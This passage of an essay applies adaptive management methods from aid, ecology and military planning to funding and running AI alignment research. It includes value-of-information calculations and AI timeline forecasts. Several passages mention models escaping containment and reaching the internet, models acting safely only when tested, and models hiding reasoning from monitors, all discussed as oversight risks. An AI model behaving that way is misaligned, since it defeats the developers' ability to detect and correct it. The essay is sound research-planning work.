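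Another difference is that AI developers compete with each other, whereas a finance ministry that reforms its budget doesn't lose customers to another ministry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal in which OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has left open where the threshold lies and what a developer must do to pass, which gives outside researchers an unusually good opportunity to draft a test. Working with two or three developers on the same draft would also make it easier for each of them to adopt it.

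### When the developer defines the problem

Under both PDIA and TWP, outsiders work on problems that insiders recognise. In aid this is somewhat democratic, since the officials and the people they serve at least belong to the same country. In AI, most of the people whom a badly aligned system could harm don't work for its developer and never chose its managers. Researchers who accept the company's statement of the problem may overlook those people's interests.

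This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A developer asks for better monitoring of training runs, the researchers get access in return, and their next three papers are about monitoring. No manager is likely to ask them whether a run should go ahead, given what the monitors miss. After two years the researchers know the staff well, hope that some of their students will find jobs there, and have come to think of that question as naive.

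The usual reply, a strong one, is that researchers who stay outside are independent but often wrong about what matters. The hypothetical nonprofit's three-week method is one example. Developers also disagree among themselves, so an outsider who works closely with them may strengthen the position of employees who share the wider concern.

Formal protections can help. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will work inside the company, with protocols covering disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Those are the right subjects, but how much protection the protocols give depends on terms such as who settles a disagreement over publication and how long the company can delay it.

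For work that aims at adoption, access seems worth the risk as long as the funder also supports other kinds of work. The group can write its own statement of the problem before the access begins, then log every change it makes at the company's request. Once or twice a year, someone who doesn't depend on the access should read the log and check which questions the group has stopped asking. The funder can also keep paying a few people who want nothing from any developer.

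### Telling adoption from mimicry

A company can adopt form without function, known as isomorphic mimicry, at least as easily as a ministry can. OpenAI candidly calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a safety case document can exist long before it meets the standard.

Even imperfect forms give people something to hold the company to. An engineer who wants to stop a training run is in a stronger position with a published rule to cite. But Mozambique's excellent public finance laws had the same potential, and officials mostly ignored them. It matters more whether the company has accepted a loss it could have avoided. OpenAI's pauses count in its favour here, although it may have lost less than it appeared to. Siddiqui reports that the company was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan, and pausing training frees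 computers to serve customers.

According to 日本時事新聞, monitors in the September incident noticed the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure can mislead, because most of the delay in September came before the order, and a faster switch would have saved less than a minute. A more relevant change is that the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. An outsider should ask for the time from breach to halt in a drill that the staff didn't know about.

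| Practice | What mimicry would also produce | What would be hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | A document for every training run | A run that the company delayed or redesigned because the argument was too weak |
| Staged reviews | Minutes showing that each review took place | Refusals and conditions, including some that cost a launch date |
| Monitoring | A statement that the company monitors all use | The share of planted violations caught, and the time taken to stop them |
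| Model Spec | A new section on supporting oversight | Better results from one model to the next on hard cases that the company has not seen |
| Outside assessors | Well-known names on a web page | A published finding that the company disliked, and a change that followed |
| Incident reports | A disclosure policy | Reports of harmless failures that nobody outside would have discovered |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. If a company has no refusals on record, its review may approve everything, or its staff may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. An outsider would have to see some of the withdrawn proposals to know which. Better test results can come from training on the tests. A group considering a partnership should choose two or three signs and agree on how to measure them before entering the partnership, because once its reputation depends on the partnership, it will have a reason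 to interpret them generously.

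## Deciding how much to spend on learning

Planted-flaw tests, reflection meetings and unannounced drills all take time from a team's main work, and a nonprofit with money for one year can't run every test it wants. Ecologists call this the dual control problem. Managers must use the same actions to look after a system and to learn how it works, and the best action for one purpose is often poor for the other.

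### Passive and active adaptive management

The fishery manager who varies the catch to learn about the stock is managing actively. An active manager sometimes takes an action that looks slightly worse because its result will help with later decisions. A passive manager takes whatever action looks best on current beliefs, then updates those beliefs from the result.

Not all ecologists use "passive" and "active" this way. In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) report that Walters and Holling used "passive" in 1990 for improving a single model and "active" for testing several at once. Westgate and colleagues prefer a later definition, based on whether the manager chooses actions partly to reduce uncertainty. This definition also suits research funding better, because a funder can hold several theories about which agenda will succeed without spending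 anything to find out which is right.

Passive management is usually easier to start, often costs less, and makes sense when better information would hardly improve the results. Active management can cause disputes, because an experiment may harm one part of a system so that the manager can learn about the whole.

### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much learning it first is expected to improve a decision. Suppose a research director has to choose between two agendas. Agenda A is a method that catches deception in small models. In arbitrary units, it is worth 100 if it scales to much larger models and 10 if it doesn't, and the director thinks the probability that it scales is 0.4. Agenda B improves the access controls around models in training and is worth 40 either way.

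If the director chooses now, A has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, which beats 40. If someone could tell the director for certain whether A scales, the director would choose A when it does and B when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. Perfect information is therefore worth 64 − 46 = 18. In general:

value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)

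Here *s* is the true state of the world (A scales or it doesn't), *a* is the action, and V(a, s) is the value of that action in that state. In the first term, the director learns the state before choosing the best action. In the second, the director must choose one action without knowing the state. The result is the most any study could be worth, so the director can reject any study that costs more than 18 without examining its design.

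Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not A scales. The value of this imperfect, or sample, information is:

value of sample information = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) × V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)

The new symbol *x* is the pilot's result, and P(s | x) is the director's belief after seeing it, which follows from Bayes' rule.

| Pilot's result | Probability | Chance that A scales, given the result | Expected value of A | Better choice |
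|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.44 | 0.73 | 75.5 | A |
| Bad news | 0.56 | 0.14 | 22.9 | B, worth 40 |

The expected value with the pilot is 0.44 × 75.5 + 0.56 × 40, or about 55.6, so the pilot adds 9.6.

The pilot is valuable only because bad news would change the director's choice. It would add nothing if the director started out 90 percent sure that A scales, because A would still be worth about 72 after bad news, more than B. The same is true if the director started out only 10 percent sure, because even good news would leave A at about 38, below B. With the original probability of 0.4, the director would choose A whatever the result if the pilot were right less than about 57 percent of the time.

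A rough version of this test, without numbers, is to ask a team what finding would make it set its method aside. Many studies that sound prudent fail the test because the team intends to continue with its method regardless of the results.

### When learning uses up the time

The calculation so far treats the pilot as free. Suppose it takes six months, during which nobody works on either agenda, and that value accrues evenly over the time left before the work stops mattering, for example because AI systems have passed the stage at which it could help. With T months left, the director gets only the share (T − 6)/T of the 55.6. The pilot pays if

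55.6 × (T − 6)/T > 46,

which requires T to be more than about 35 months. With 24 months left, running the pilot first yields 41.7, less than choosing A without any study.

The director could also start A at once and treat the first six months of work as the test. If the results are bad, the team switches to B. With 24 months left, the first six months yield 46 × 6/24 = 11.5 and the other eighteen yield 55.6 × 18/24 = 41.7, for a total of 53.2. This assumes that the team loses nothing by switching, which is rarely true, and that it learns as much from doing A as it would from the pilot.

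| Months left | Choose A and never review it | Run the pilot, then choose | Start A, switch after six months on bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46 | 27.8 | 50.8 |
| 24 | 46 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| 36 | 46 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
| 60 | 46 | 50.0 | 54.6 |

Short timelines weaken the case for studying before acting much more than the case for learning while acting. A director who expects 12 months instead of 60 should drop the pilot but keep the six-month review, which still adds nearly 5. It would be a mistake to conclude that short timelines leave no time to learn. Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, observe a similar mistake among natural resource managers, who have little reason to learn when they give hardly any weight to the future.

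The most doubtful assumption is that the team learns as much from the work as from the pilot. Research teams often spend their first months building software and collecting data, and still know little at the review about whether the method scales. If the answer from those months is right only 60 percent of the time, the total for 24 months falls from 53.2 to 46.9, barely better than never reviewing A. The team can avoid some of this loss by doing the doubtful part first, such as by running a crude version of the method on a larger model before refining it on a small one. It could also put a quarter of its staff on the pilot while the others work on A, which yields about 50.3 if value falls in proportion to the staff taken away.

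The assumption that value accrues evenly is also a simplification. A three-quarters-finished tool may be useless to a developer, in which case switching at month six wastes all the work done so far and may leave too little time to finish B. Agendas that produce something usable along the way are easier to manage adaptively.

In this example the director learns something from the agenda that looks best, so a passive manager would do well. Suppose instead that the director thinks A has only a 0.3 chance of scaling. A is then worth 37 and B 40. A passive manager chooses B, learns nothing about A, and gets 40. An active manager works on A for six months anyway. With 24 months left, this gives up less than one unit at first and raises the expected total to 46.9, under the same generous assumptions about switching and learning. A passive manager can get stuck on a safe choice like B, because working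 on B never produces the evidence that would overturn that choice. A funder who renews only the agendas that look best today runs the same risk.

### A success with ducks

The best-known success in ecology is a programme for regulating duck hunting in the United States. Officials had argued for years about how much hunting ducks could withstand. In 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service turned the argument into four competing models of the mallard population in the middle of the continent. The models combined two disputes:

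- If deaths from hunting are *additive*, each duck that hunters shoot means one fewer in spring. If they are *compensatory*, many of those ducks would have died anyway, or their deaths improve the survival of others.
- If reproduction depends *strongly* on density, a smaller population breeds much faster and recovers quickly. If it depends *weakly* on density, recovery is slower.

Each model started with a weight of 0.25. The agency's yearly procedure appears in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). Officials choose from a short list of hunting seasons (restrictive, moderate, liberal or closed) using a calculation that combines the number of ducks, the number of ponds and the weights. Each model then predicts the next breeding population. After the next survey, officials update the weights with Bayes' rule:

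new weight of a model = old weight × probability of the count under that model ÷ the sum of the same product over all the models

For example, if one model made the observed count twice as likely as each of the others did, its weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. The next year's choice uses the new weights.

By 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave 90 percent of the weight to weak density dependence but only 60 percent to additive mortality, which it called "equivocal". Johnson (2011) reports in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* that the new weights made the hunting policy more conservative than in the early years. The programme had therefore changed a decision because of evidence, which happens less often than one might expect. Yet twelve years of surveys across a continent had raised the weight on additive mortality only from 50 percent to 60.

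The programme is passive, because officials do not choose hunting seasons to learn from the results. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002) compared it with an ideal active version in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests* and expected the passive one to do nearly as well. They said this result depended on the models, objectives and hunting options available, so it doesn't show that passive management is generally good enough. Still, the comparison shows that a team should estimate the gain from deliberate experiments before paying for them.

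Ducks were a favourable case for several reasons. Officials make the decision every year and can reverse a bad choice the next. They have few options, and one agency has the authority to choose. Aerial surveys, banding and questionnaires to hunters supply the data. Williams and Brown describe a smaller programme with many of the same features at Denali National Park in Alaska, where managers decide each year how many golden eagle nesting sites to close to hikers. The managers weigh three models, in which hikers have no effect, a moderate effect or a substantial effect on the eagles.

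Twenty years into the duck programme, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (*Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, 2015) credited it with reducing the long-standing conflict over regulations. Several of them helped to develop the programme, so their assessment isn't independent, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the ducks without it. But a reduction in conflict is plausible, since people who disagree about biology can each have a model among those being compared and agree in advance how the surveys will count for or against it. The same arrangement might help researchers who disagree about which agendas are promising.

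The programme's learning had limits that better statistics could not remove. *Governing for Learning*, an undated paper by Johnson and Pine on the institutions behind adaptive management, reports that managers eventually realised that the largest sustainable harvest was a poor measure of what people wanted, which was for hunters to take part and be satisfied. Comparing predicted and observed duck counts would not have revealed this. Managers have also had trouble coordinating hunting rules with habitat protection, which is the responsibility of other authorities. According to the *Waterfowl Season Outlook* from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, scientists now attribute yearly changes in duck numbers far more to habitat, especially water on the prairies, than to hunting at current levels. An organisation can become very good at learning about the factor it controls even when another factor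 has more effect on the outcome.

### Why most attempts never became experiments

Walters, who helped invent adaptive management, reviewed its record three decades later in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). More than 100 case studies had described attempts to use it, on problems from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Walters counts most of them as failures because nobody ran an experimental programme. In the handful that had an experimental plan, monitoring had serious problems.

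Westgate and colleagues systematically searched for articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, then applied stricter and stricter tests to them.

| What remained at each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that mentioned adaptive management | 1,336 |
| Articles that strongly emphasised it | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
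| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with an underlying model | 13 |

Their abstract instead describes the last 13 as the projects with published monitoring data, but the pattern is the same either way. Fewer than 5 percent of the articles described anyone doing adaptive management. Most of the 13 projects ran for ten years or less, and the longest, the duck programme, ran for 25. None was a fisheries project, although much of the early work on adaptive management concerned fisheries.

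The count probably misses some work, because agencies often publish results only in their own reports and 58 of the articles described projects that were just starting. Walters's conclusion matches the count, and he had no obvious motive to play down the successes of his own method. Still, both reviews mainly show how rarely organisations get as far as an experiment, and offer much less evidence about whether experiments improve decisions.

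Walters traces most failures to three causes: agencies lacked resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody took on the hard work of planning and running a complicated programme. Westgate and colleagues add other causes. Funding ends or the project's champion leaves. Laws and customs forbid the strongly contrasting treatments that would be most informative, such as burning a forest more often than usual. Many agencies believe they are already managing adaptively because they adjust their work when something goes wrong. Academic researchers also gain little, because articles on adaptive projects attracted no more citations than unrelated articles from the same journals.

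Public and legal support does not solve the monitoring problem. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, describes California's network of marine protected areas, where the law required an adaptive approach and many people helped choose the sites. But there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which areas, if any, were doing good.

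Johnson and Pine regard such failures as predictable. If an official publishes assumptions and predictions, critics can quote them when a prediction fails, while an official who avoids them can blame bad luck. When an invasive fish threatened the Grand Canyon, people wanted one authoritative prediction of how bad the invasion would be. Johnson and Pine think it would have been better to write down rival hypotheses and decide in advance which observations would change the plan. They also describe a common kind of restoration programme that collects data for years without writing down alternative hypotheses or any rule for changing the plan, so the data never affect a decision.

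*Avoiding the pitfalls of adaptive management implementation in Swedish silviculture* (Rist, Felton and colleagues, 2016) is more hopeful. It argues that much of the pessimism lacks empirical support, and that adaptive management can in principle be applied to any kind of problem, given enough resources and a sensible breakdown of what is uncertain. It also argues that critics blame the technique for the failures of the institutions around it. This defence is fair, but it helps a funder little, because a funder also has to work through an institution and usually has too few resources.

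### Which of these problems alignment research shares

Johnson and Pine list questions that managers should answer before adopting adaptive management, and recommend another method if any answer is no. The table adapts these questions to two decisions in alignment. Its answers are judgements about typical cases.

| Question | A funder's yearly choice among research agendas | A developer's release of a model far more capable than earlier ones |
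|---|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker have the authority? | Yes | Yes, within the law |
| Does the decision recur? | Yes | Partly, since each release involves a different model |
| Can those involved agree on measurable objectives? | Partly | Partly, since speed competes with caution |
| Can they list the options? | Yes | Yes: release, restrict or delay |
| Can researchers state rival predictions? | Usually | With difficulty, if earlier models are a poor guide |
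| Would monitoring show which prediction was right? | Sometimes | Only if failures are visible |
| Can the decision-maker reverse the decision? | Yes, at some cost | Not always |

The funder's decision is a reasonable candidate, though a weaker one than duck hunting. The release decision fails or nearly fails several of the questions, so a developer shouldn't rely on learning from releases alone.

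*Feedback* in alignment is fast in one way: researchers can run many experiments in days, while duck managers get one new population count a year. The bigger problem is that feedback is ambiguous. A model may behave well because it is safe or because it recognises a test, and a monitor may raise no alarms because the model is well behaved or because the monitor misses everything. Planting flaws helps because researchers then know the right answer. For methods aimed at future systems, feedback is both slow and ambiguous. Lee (1999) notes in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that adaptive management may not produce predictions or control in time to be useful. This could well happen with a method that can't be properly tested until the systems are powerful.

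Alignment researchers who work on small models can replicate experiments much more easily than most ecologists can. They can copy a model exactly, train twenty versions that differ in one respect, and compare them. They can't replicate the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat, or a campaign to get a developer to adopt a tool. Ecologists face the same limit on the Colorado River, where managers release water from one dam and have no second river for comparison. The ecologists write down several models of how the river works and see which best predicts the effects of each release. In the same way, the invented nonprofit's team would learn more from its forecast for a developer's next model if it also wrote down a rival forecast.

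But the next model will also differ from the last one. Williams and Brown discuss this problem in the context of climate change, which alters the processes managers are trying to learn about. They suggest, among other things, tracking whatever is driving the change. For an alignment team, this could mean testing a method on a series of increasingly capable models and looking at the trend, since a high score on the latest model is weak evidence that the method will work on the next one if scores have been falling.

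*Unwillingness to risk a bad outcome* is a poor excuse for a funder to avoid grants chosen partly for what they will teach. If such a grant turns out badly, the funder loses some money and some standing. A funder with twenty grants can afford to make two or three like this. The researchers bear a greater risk, because a well-run test that shows their agenda doesn't work may leave them without funding. A funder who wants honest tests should promise support for a period after a negative result. For a developer, the same unwillingness is often justified. Nobody should weaken the safeguards on a powerful model with access to real systems just to learn how much the safeguards matter.

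### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The pilot example assumes that a wrong choice only wastes time, but some mistakes do more harm, which changes the calculation. With 24 months left, starting A at once is worth 11.5 more than running the pilot first. Suppose that starting A gives an experimental model access to a company's systems, and that a pilot in an isolated environment would remove the risk of an irreversible disaster. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, starting at once is better only if it raises the chance of disaster by less than about 1.15 percentage points. For a loss of 10,000, the limit is about 0.115 percentage points. Hardly anyone can estimate such risks that precisely, so a team should ask whether it could recover from an action before comparing expected values.

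Most research mistakes are recoverable. A team can drop a failed method, and a funder can end a grant, though some of the staff will already have moved on. But a developer can't take back model weights once other people have copied them, and researchers can't withdraw a published technique for evading safeguards. If a model copies itself outside its developer's control, switching off the original may not be enough. OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026 didn't reach that point, but staff learned of a containment failure only after it happened.

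Westgate and colleagues report that adaptive management of extremely rare species can be very difficult if not impossible, because there are too few populations to try different treatments on. In New Zealand, researchers learned useful things about the hihi, a threatened bird, even though their first attempt to reintroduce it failed. If they had experimented on the last population and lost it, the lesson would have been useless because there would have been no hihi left to apply it to.

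The usual remedy is to increase exposure gradually, first testing the model in isolation, then giving it a few privileges, then more. Each stage limits the damage and provides evidence for the next. This works if a system that would fail badly at a later stage also shows some sign of it at an earlier one. A model that behaves well until it has the ability and opportunity to misbehave would pass every early stage. Repeating those stages more carefully would add little, so the developer would need other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings or a sound argument for why its training should have produced reliable behaviour. This is one reason to keep funding slow theoretical work even when timelines are short, provided it could finish in time to affect a decision.

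Waiting can also be an irreversible choice. If a research group spends six months on a careful pilot and the developer releases its model without waiting for the results, the pilot protects nobody from that release, and a rough test delivered in two weeks would have been better. If the developer has agreed to hold the model until the results arrive, the six-month wait may do little harm. The group should find out which situation it is in before designing the study.

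## Deciding when to change course

A team that learns from its work still needs a rule for when those lessons should change its plan. Without one, the team can dismiss each piece of bad news in isolation, or change direction every time a forecast moves and finish nothing. One remedy is to agree in advance on triggers, which are observations that require the team to review or change the plan.

### Assumptions that someone watches

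Most links in a theory of change depend on people or events outside the team's control. The invented nonprofit expects the developer's assessment staff to run its shortened check before each release, the check to flag deceptive models that the usual tests miss, and the release manager to hold those models back. A logframe would list these assumptions in its last column but would not assign anyone to monitor them.

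Each assumption therefore needs an indicator, a trigger, someone responsible for checking the indicator, and a response the team has planned in advance. The nonprofit's list might look like this.

| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release timetable leaves time for the check | Days allowed for testing | Fewer than three days, two releases in a row | A member of the assessment staff | Move the check to the review before staff use |
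| The method works on newer models | Planted flaws caught on each new model | Fewer than six in ten on two successive models | A researcher who didn't design the method | Spend one cycle finding out why, then repair the method or drop it |
| Planted flaws resemble natural ones | Whether the method flags models with flaws that users found later | It misses two of the first three | An engineer from the investigations group | Withdraw the claimed detection rate; build new tests from the natural flaws |
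| The manager acts on flags | What happens after each flag | One flagged model goes out unexplained | The nonprofit's director | Stop work on accuracy and take the matter to the manager's superiors |
| There is time to finish | The chance that the work will still matter in a year | Below 50 percent | A board member | Release a rough version now |

Every trigger here is a number or an event. A vague trigger such as "adoption is disappointing" would let the team keep waiting another quarter. The researcher who designed the method is also the wrong person to judge whether it has stopped working. The response to a trigger can be a review instead of a change of plan, as long as the review ends in a written decision. Preparing the response early shows the team whether it can be carried out. For example, the nonprofit can only move its check to an earlier review if it knows who runs that review.

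### Strategy Testing

The Asia Foundation developed Strategy Testing with Australian funding for programmes whose route to the goal was likely to change. Every three or four months, the whole team stops its ordinary work, usually for a day, to re-examine its theory of change (Ladner 2015, *Strategy Testing*). This review covers the whole strategy, whereas a PDIA team asks what it learned from its last short cycle.

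The team first reviews a timeline of outside events, decisions, achievements and roadblocks since the last session. It then works down the theory of change from the problem to the final outcome, asking at each level whether anything it has learned changes the statement. It revises the theory of change with the edits visible, and uses a form to justify each edit and note its effect on budgets and operations. A regional office reads all this and questions the reasoning.

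In Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia, one team had spent a lot of time mentoring a new unit of city officials who worked in the informal settlements. The mentoring built good relationships with the mayor's office, but at a quarterly session the team saw that it wasn't leading to the programme's goal. After much debate, the team cut the mentoring back to helping the unit gather information for the mayor. According to Ladner, this led to community mapping that the city used in its budgeting. The team reduced the work gradually, which is common because contracts and relationships make a sudden exit difficult.

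By August 2015, sixteen initiatives in ten countries had used the method. In an internal survey, all 11 staff members who responded found it useful, and seven said their programme worked quite or very differently as a result, though so few responses to an employer's own survey are weak evidence. Oxfam's *Of Sasquatches and Flexible Programming* gives the outside view of a researcher who was studying the foundation's work for ODI and sat in on a session in Cambodia. The researcher considered it a genuine effort to work flexibly, and thought such efforts were rare. One South Asian grants programme stopped using the method because nobody expected the programme's design to change, which seems a sensible reason.

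Strategy Testing ensures a discussion but has no rule for what should follow. The Asia Foundation (2016) acknowledged that it was less clear how teams should judge when to stay on course and when to change course. It warned that programmes may simply react to events if they have no measures of whether the present course is working. Triggers fill part of this gap and also cover the months between sessions, when Ladner advises teams to act on critical news without waiting for the next session.

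### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts with an existing plan and looks for its underlying assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could make it fail. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls important assumptions "load-bearing". RAND's summary of the book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

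For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the planners prepare up to three things:

- A **signpost** is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
- A **shaping action** tries to control whether the assumption fails. The nonprofit might ask the developer to write its check into the release policy.
- A **hedging action** prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. The nonprofit might brief a second manager in case the first one leaves.

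People find it hard to notice what they take for granted, so the RAND team devised an exercise for a 30-year Army plan. Participants imagined waking after 30 years asleep. They could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out the Army's new role. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. An alignment team could imagine waking in December 2028. If someone asks "Do developers still let outsiders examine their models?", the team has identified continued access as an assumption to watch.

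Dewar and colleagues warn against ruling out ways an assumption could fail just because they look unlikely. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most likely way for that assumption to fail, but the threat did disappear.

Dewar and colleagues' clearest example of a signpost comes from the oil company Shell. Shell was considering an expensive platform for a North Atlantic gas field, and the plan assumed gas prices would hold. Prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European governments dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas and oil. Shell's planners named people who might lead a Soviet opening, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz,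 a former Shell planner, and Dewar and colleagues had to presume that Shell then acted on this sign.

Few signposts are this clear. Participants in the Army exercise could not find a single event that would settle whether the United Nations was taking over as the world's main peacekeeper, one of the futures they considered. For such cases, Dewar and colleagues suggest counting instances for and against, and judging how many would be enough. Most individual pieces of evidence about the pace of AI are similarly inconclusive.

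Planners also have to decide which actions to take before any signpost appears. The rule compares two lengths of time:

wait for the signpost if warning time ≥ response time; otherwise consider acting now.

Even if no warning is likely, the team can wait if it could respond quickly enough after the failure. For example, if the nonprofit would have a month's notice of a shorter testing period and could adjust in two weeks, it can wait. But if the developer could end the nonprofit's access overnight, and an agreement with another developer takes five months, the nonprofit should start talking to the other developer now.

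Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works. They judge a method by whether planners find it useful, a test about as demanding as the Asia Foundation's survey.

### Adaptation pathways

When new national climate scenarios appeared in the Netherlands in 2006, officials had to update every strategic plan based on the old ones. Repeating this for each new set of scenarios would be expensive. Dutch researchers responded by first asking under what conditions a measure would stop meeting its objective, and then when those conditions might arrive. They call such a condition a tipping point. If a sea wall is adequate up to one metre of sea-level rise, a new climate scenario changes the expected date of failure but not the one-metre limit.

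Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built this idea into a full planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line follows a measure forward in time to its tipping point, and stations show where planners can switch to another measure.

In a teaching example, a fictitious river is too shallow for boats on 29 days in an average year, against a target of about seven. If the planners switched to medium-sized ships, the river would miss the target again almost at once. Large-scale dredging would meet it for a century, but would commit them to more work than they yet need. They prefer to start with small-scale dredging, which would meet the target for decades, though for less time if the climate changes a lot. To keep large-scale dredging and smaller ships available for later, they find places to put the extra soil and measure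 how often the river runs low.

The signal to transfer to the next measure has to come early enough for that measure to be ready before the tipping point. It may also need a different indicator, because floods and droughts are too rare to show a trend quickly. Planners may learn more from something that changes steadily. For the invented nonprofit, one such indicator is the trend in its detection rate across models.

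A research agenda for monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning has a fairly clear tipping point. It stops being useful once models can do dangerous work without writing down the important steps, whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. A funder could support the agenda now and keep two researchers on methods that examine a model's internal activity, so that it has a team to expand if the first approach fails. The tipping point would be hard to detect, because nobody can measure how much a model reasons silently as well as water engineers can measure a river's depth. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on a plan for the Rhine Delta and concluded only that it deserved further testing and use.

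| | Strategy Testing | Assumption-based planning | Adaptation pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting question | Do we still believe our theory of change? | Which assumptions could bring down the plan? | When does each measure stop working, and what could follow it? |
| Occasion for a change | A session every three or four months, or major news | A signpost, or too little warning to wait for one | Monitoring that shows a tipping point approaching |
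| What the team prepares | Questions and a record of past changes | Signposts, shaping actions and hedges | A sequence of measures, with later options kept open |
| Main weakness | No rule for when to change | The planners have to imagine the right failures | Someone has to be able to measure the conditions |

A small team could combine these methods. Each year it could identify the assumptions its plan depends on, and each quarter it could review its theory of change. It could map pathways only where a later change would be expensive.

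### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Many alignment plans assume a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach stated levels of capability. The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how far careful forecasters can shift their timelines. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and his co-authors' medians were later still, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

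That August, the safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible. The length of software task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Around the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term refers to AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

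The forecasts then shortened again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. By April, the AI Futures Project (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident.

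Twelve weeks later, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term marks the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

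The main cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

The new forecast has clear limits. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it measured only one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. They used several methods, with central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but some of these methods share evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, a forecaster whose model assigned a 4 percent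 probability to what then seems to have happened should change the model.

Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were also too slow.

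Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for five benchmarks with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Most of the others were fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. Forecasting a test score a year ahead is much easier than forecasting when AI will replace researchers. The lesson for research plans may be that an expert's central estimate for such a date can move by a year or more in either direction within a few months.

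### When to switch agendas

A research director needs to estimate only whether an agenda will have time to pay off before AI surpasses its makers, not exactly when that will happen. In a hypothetical example, a long agenda is worth 100 if at least four years remain and nothing otherwise, while a short agenda is worth 40 in any case. If *p* is the probability that at least four years remain, the long agenda has an expected value of 100*p*, so the director should prefer it when *p* is above 40 percent.

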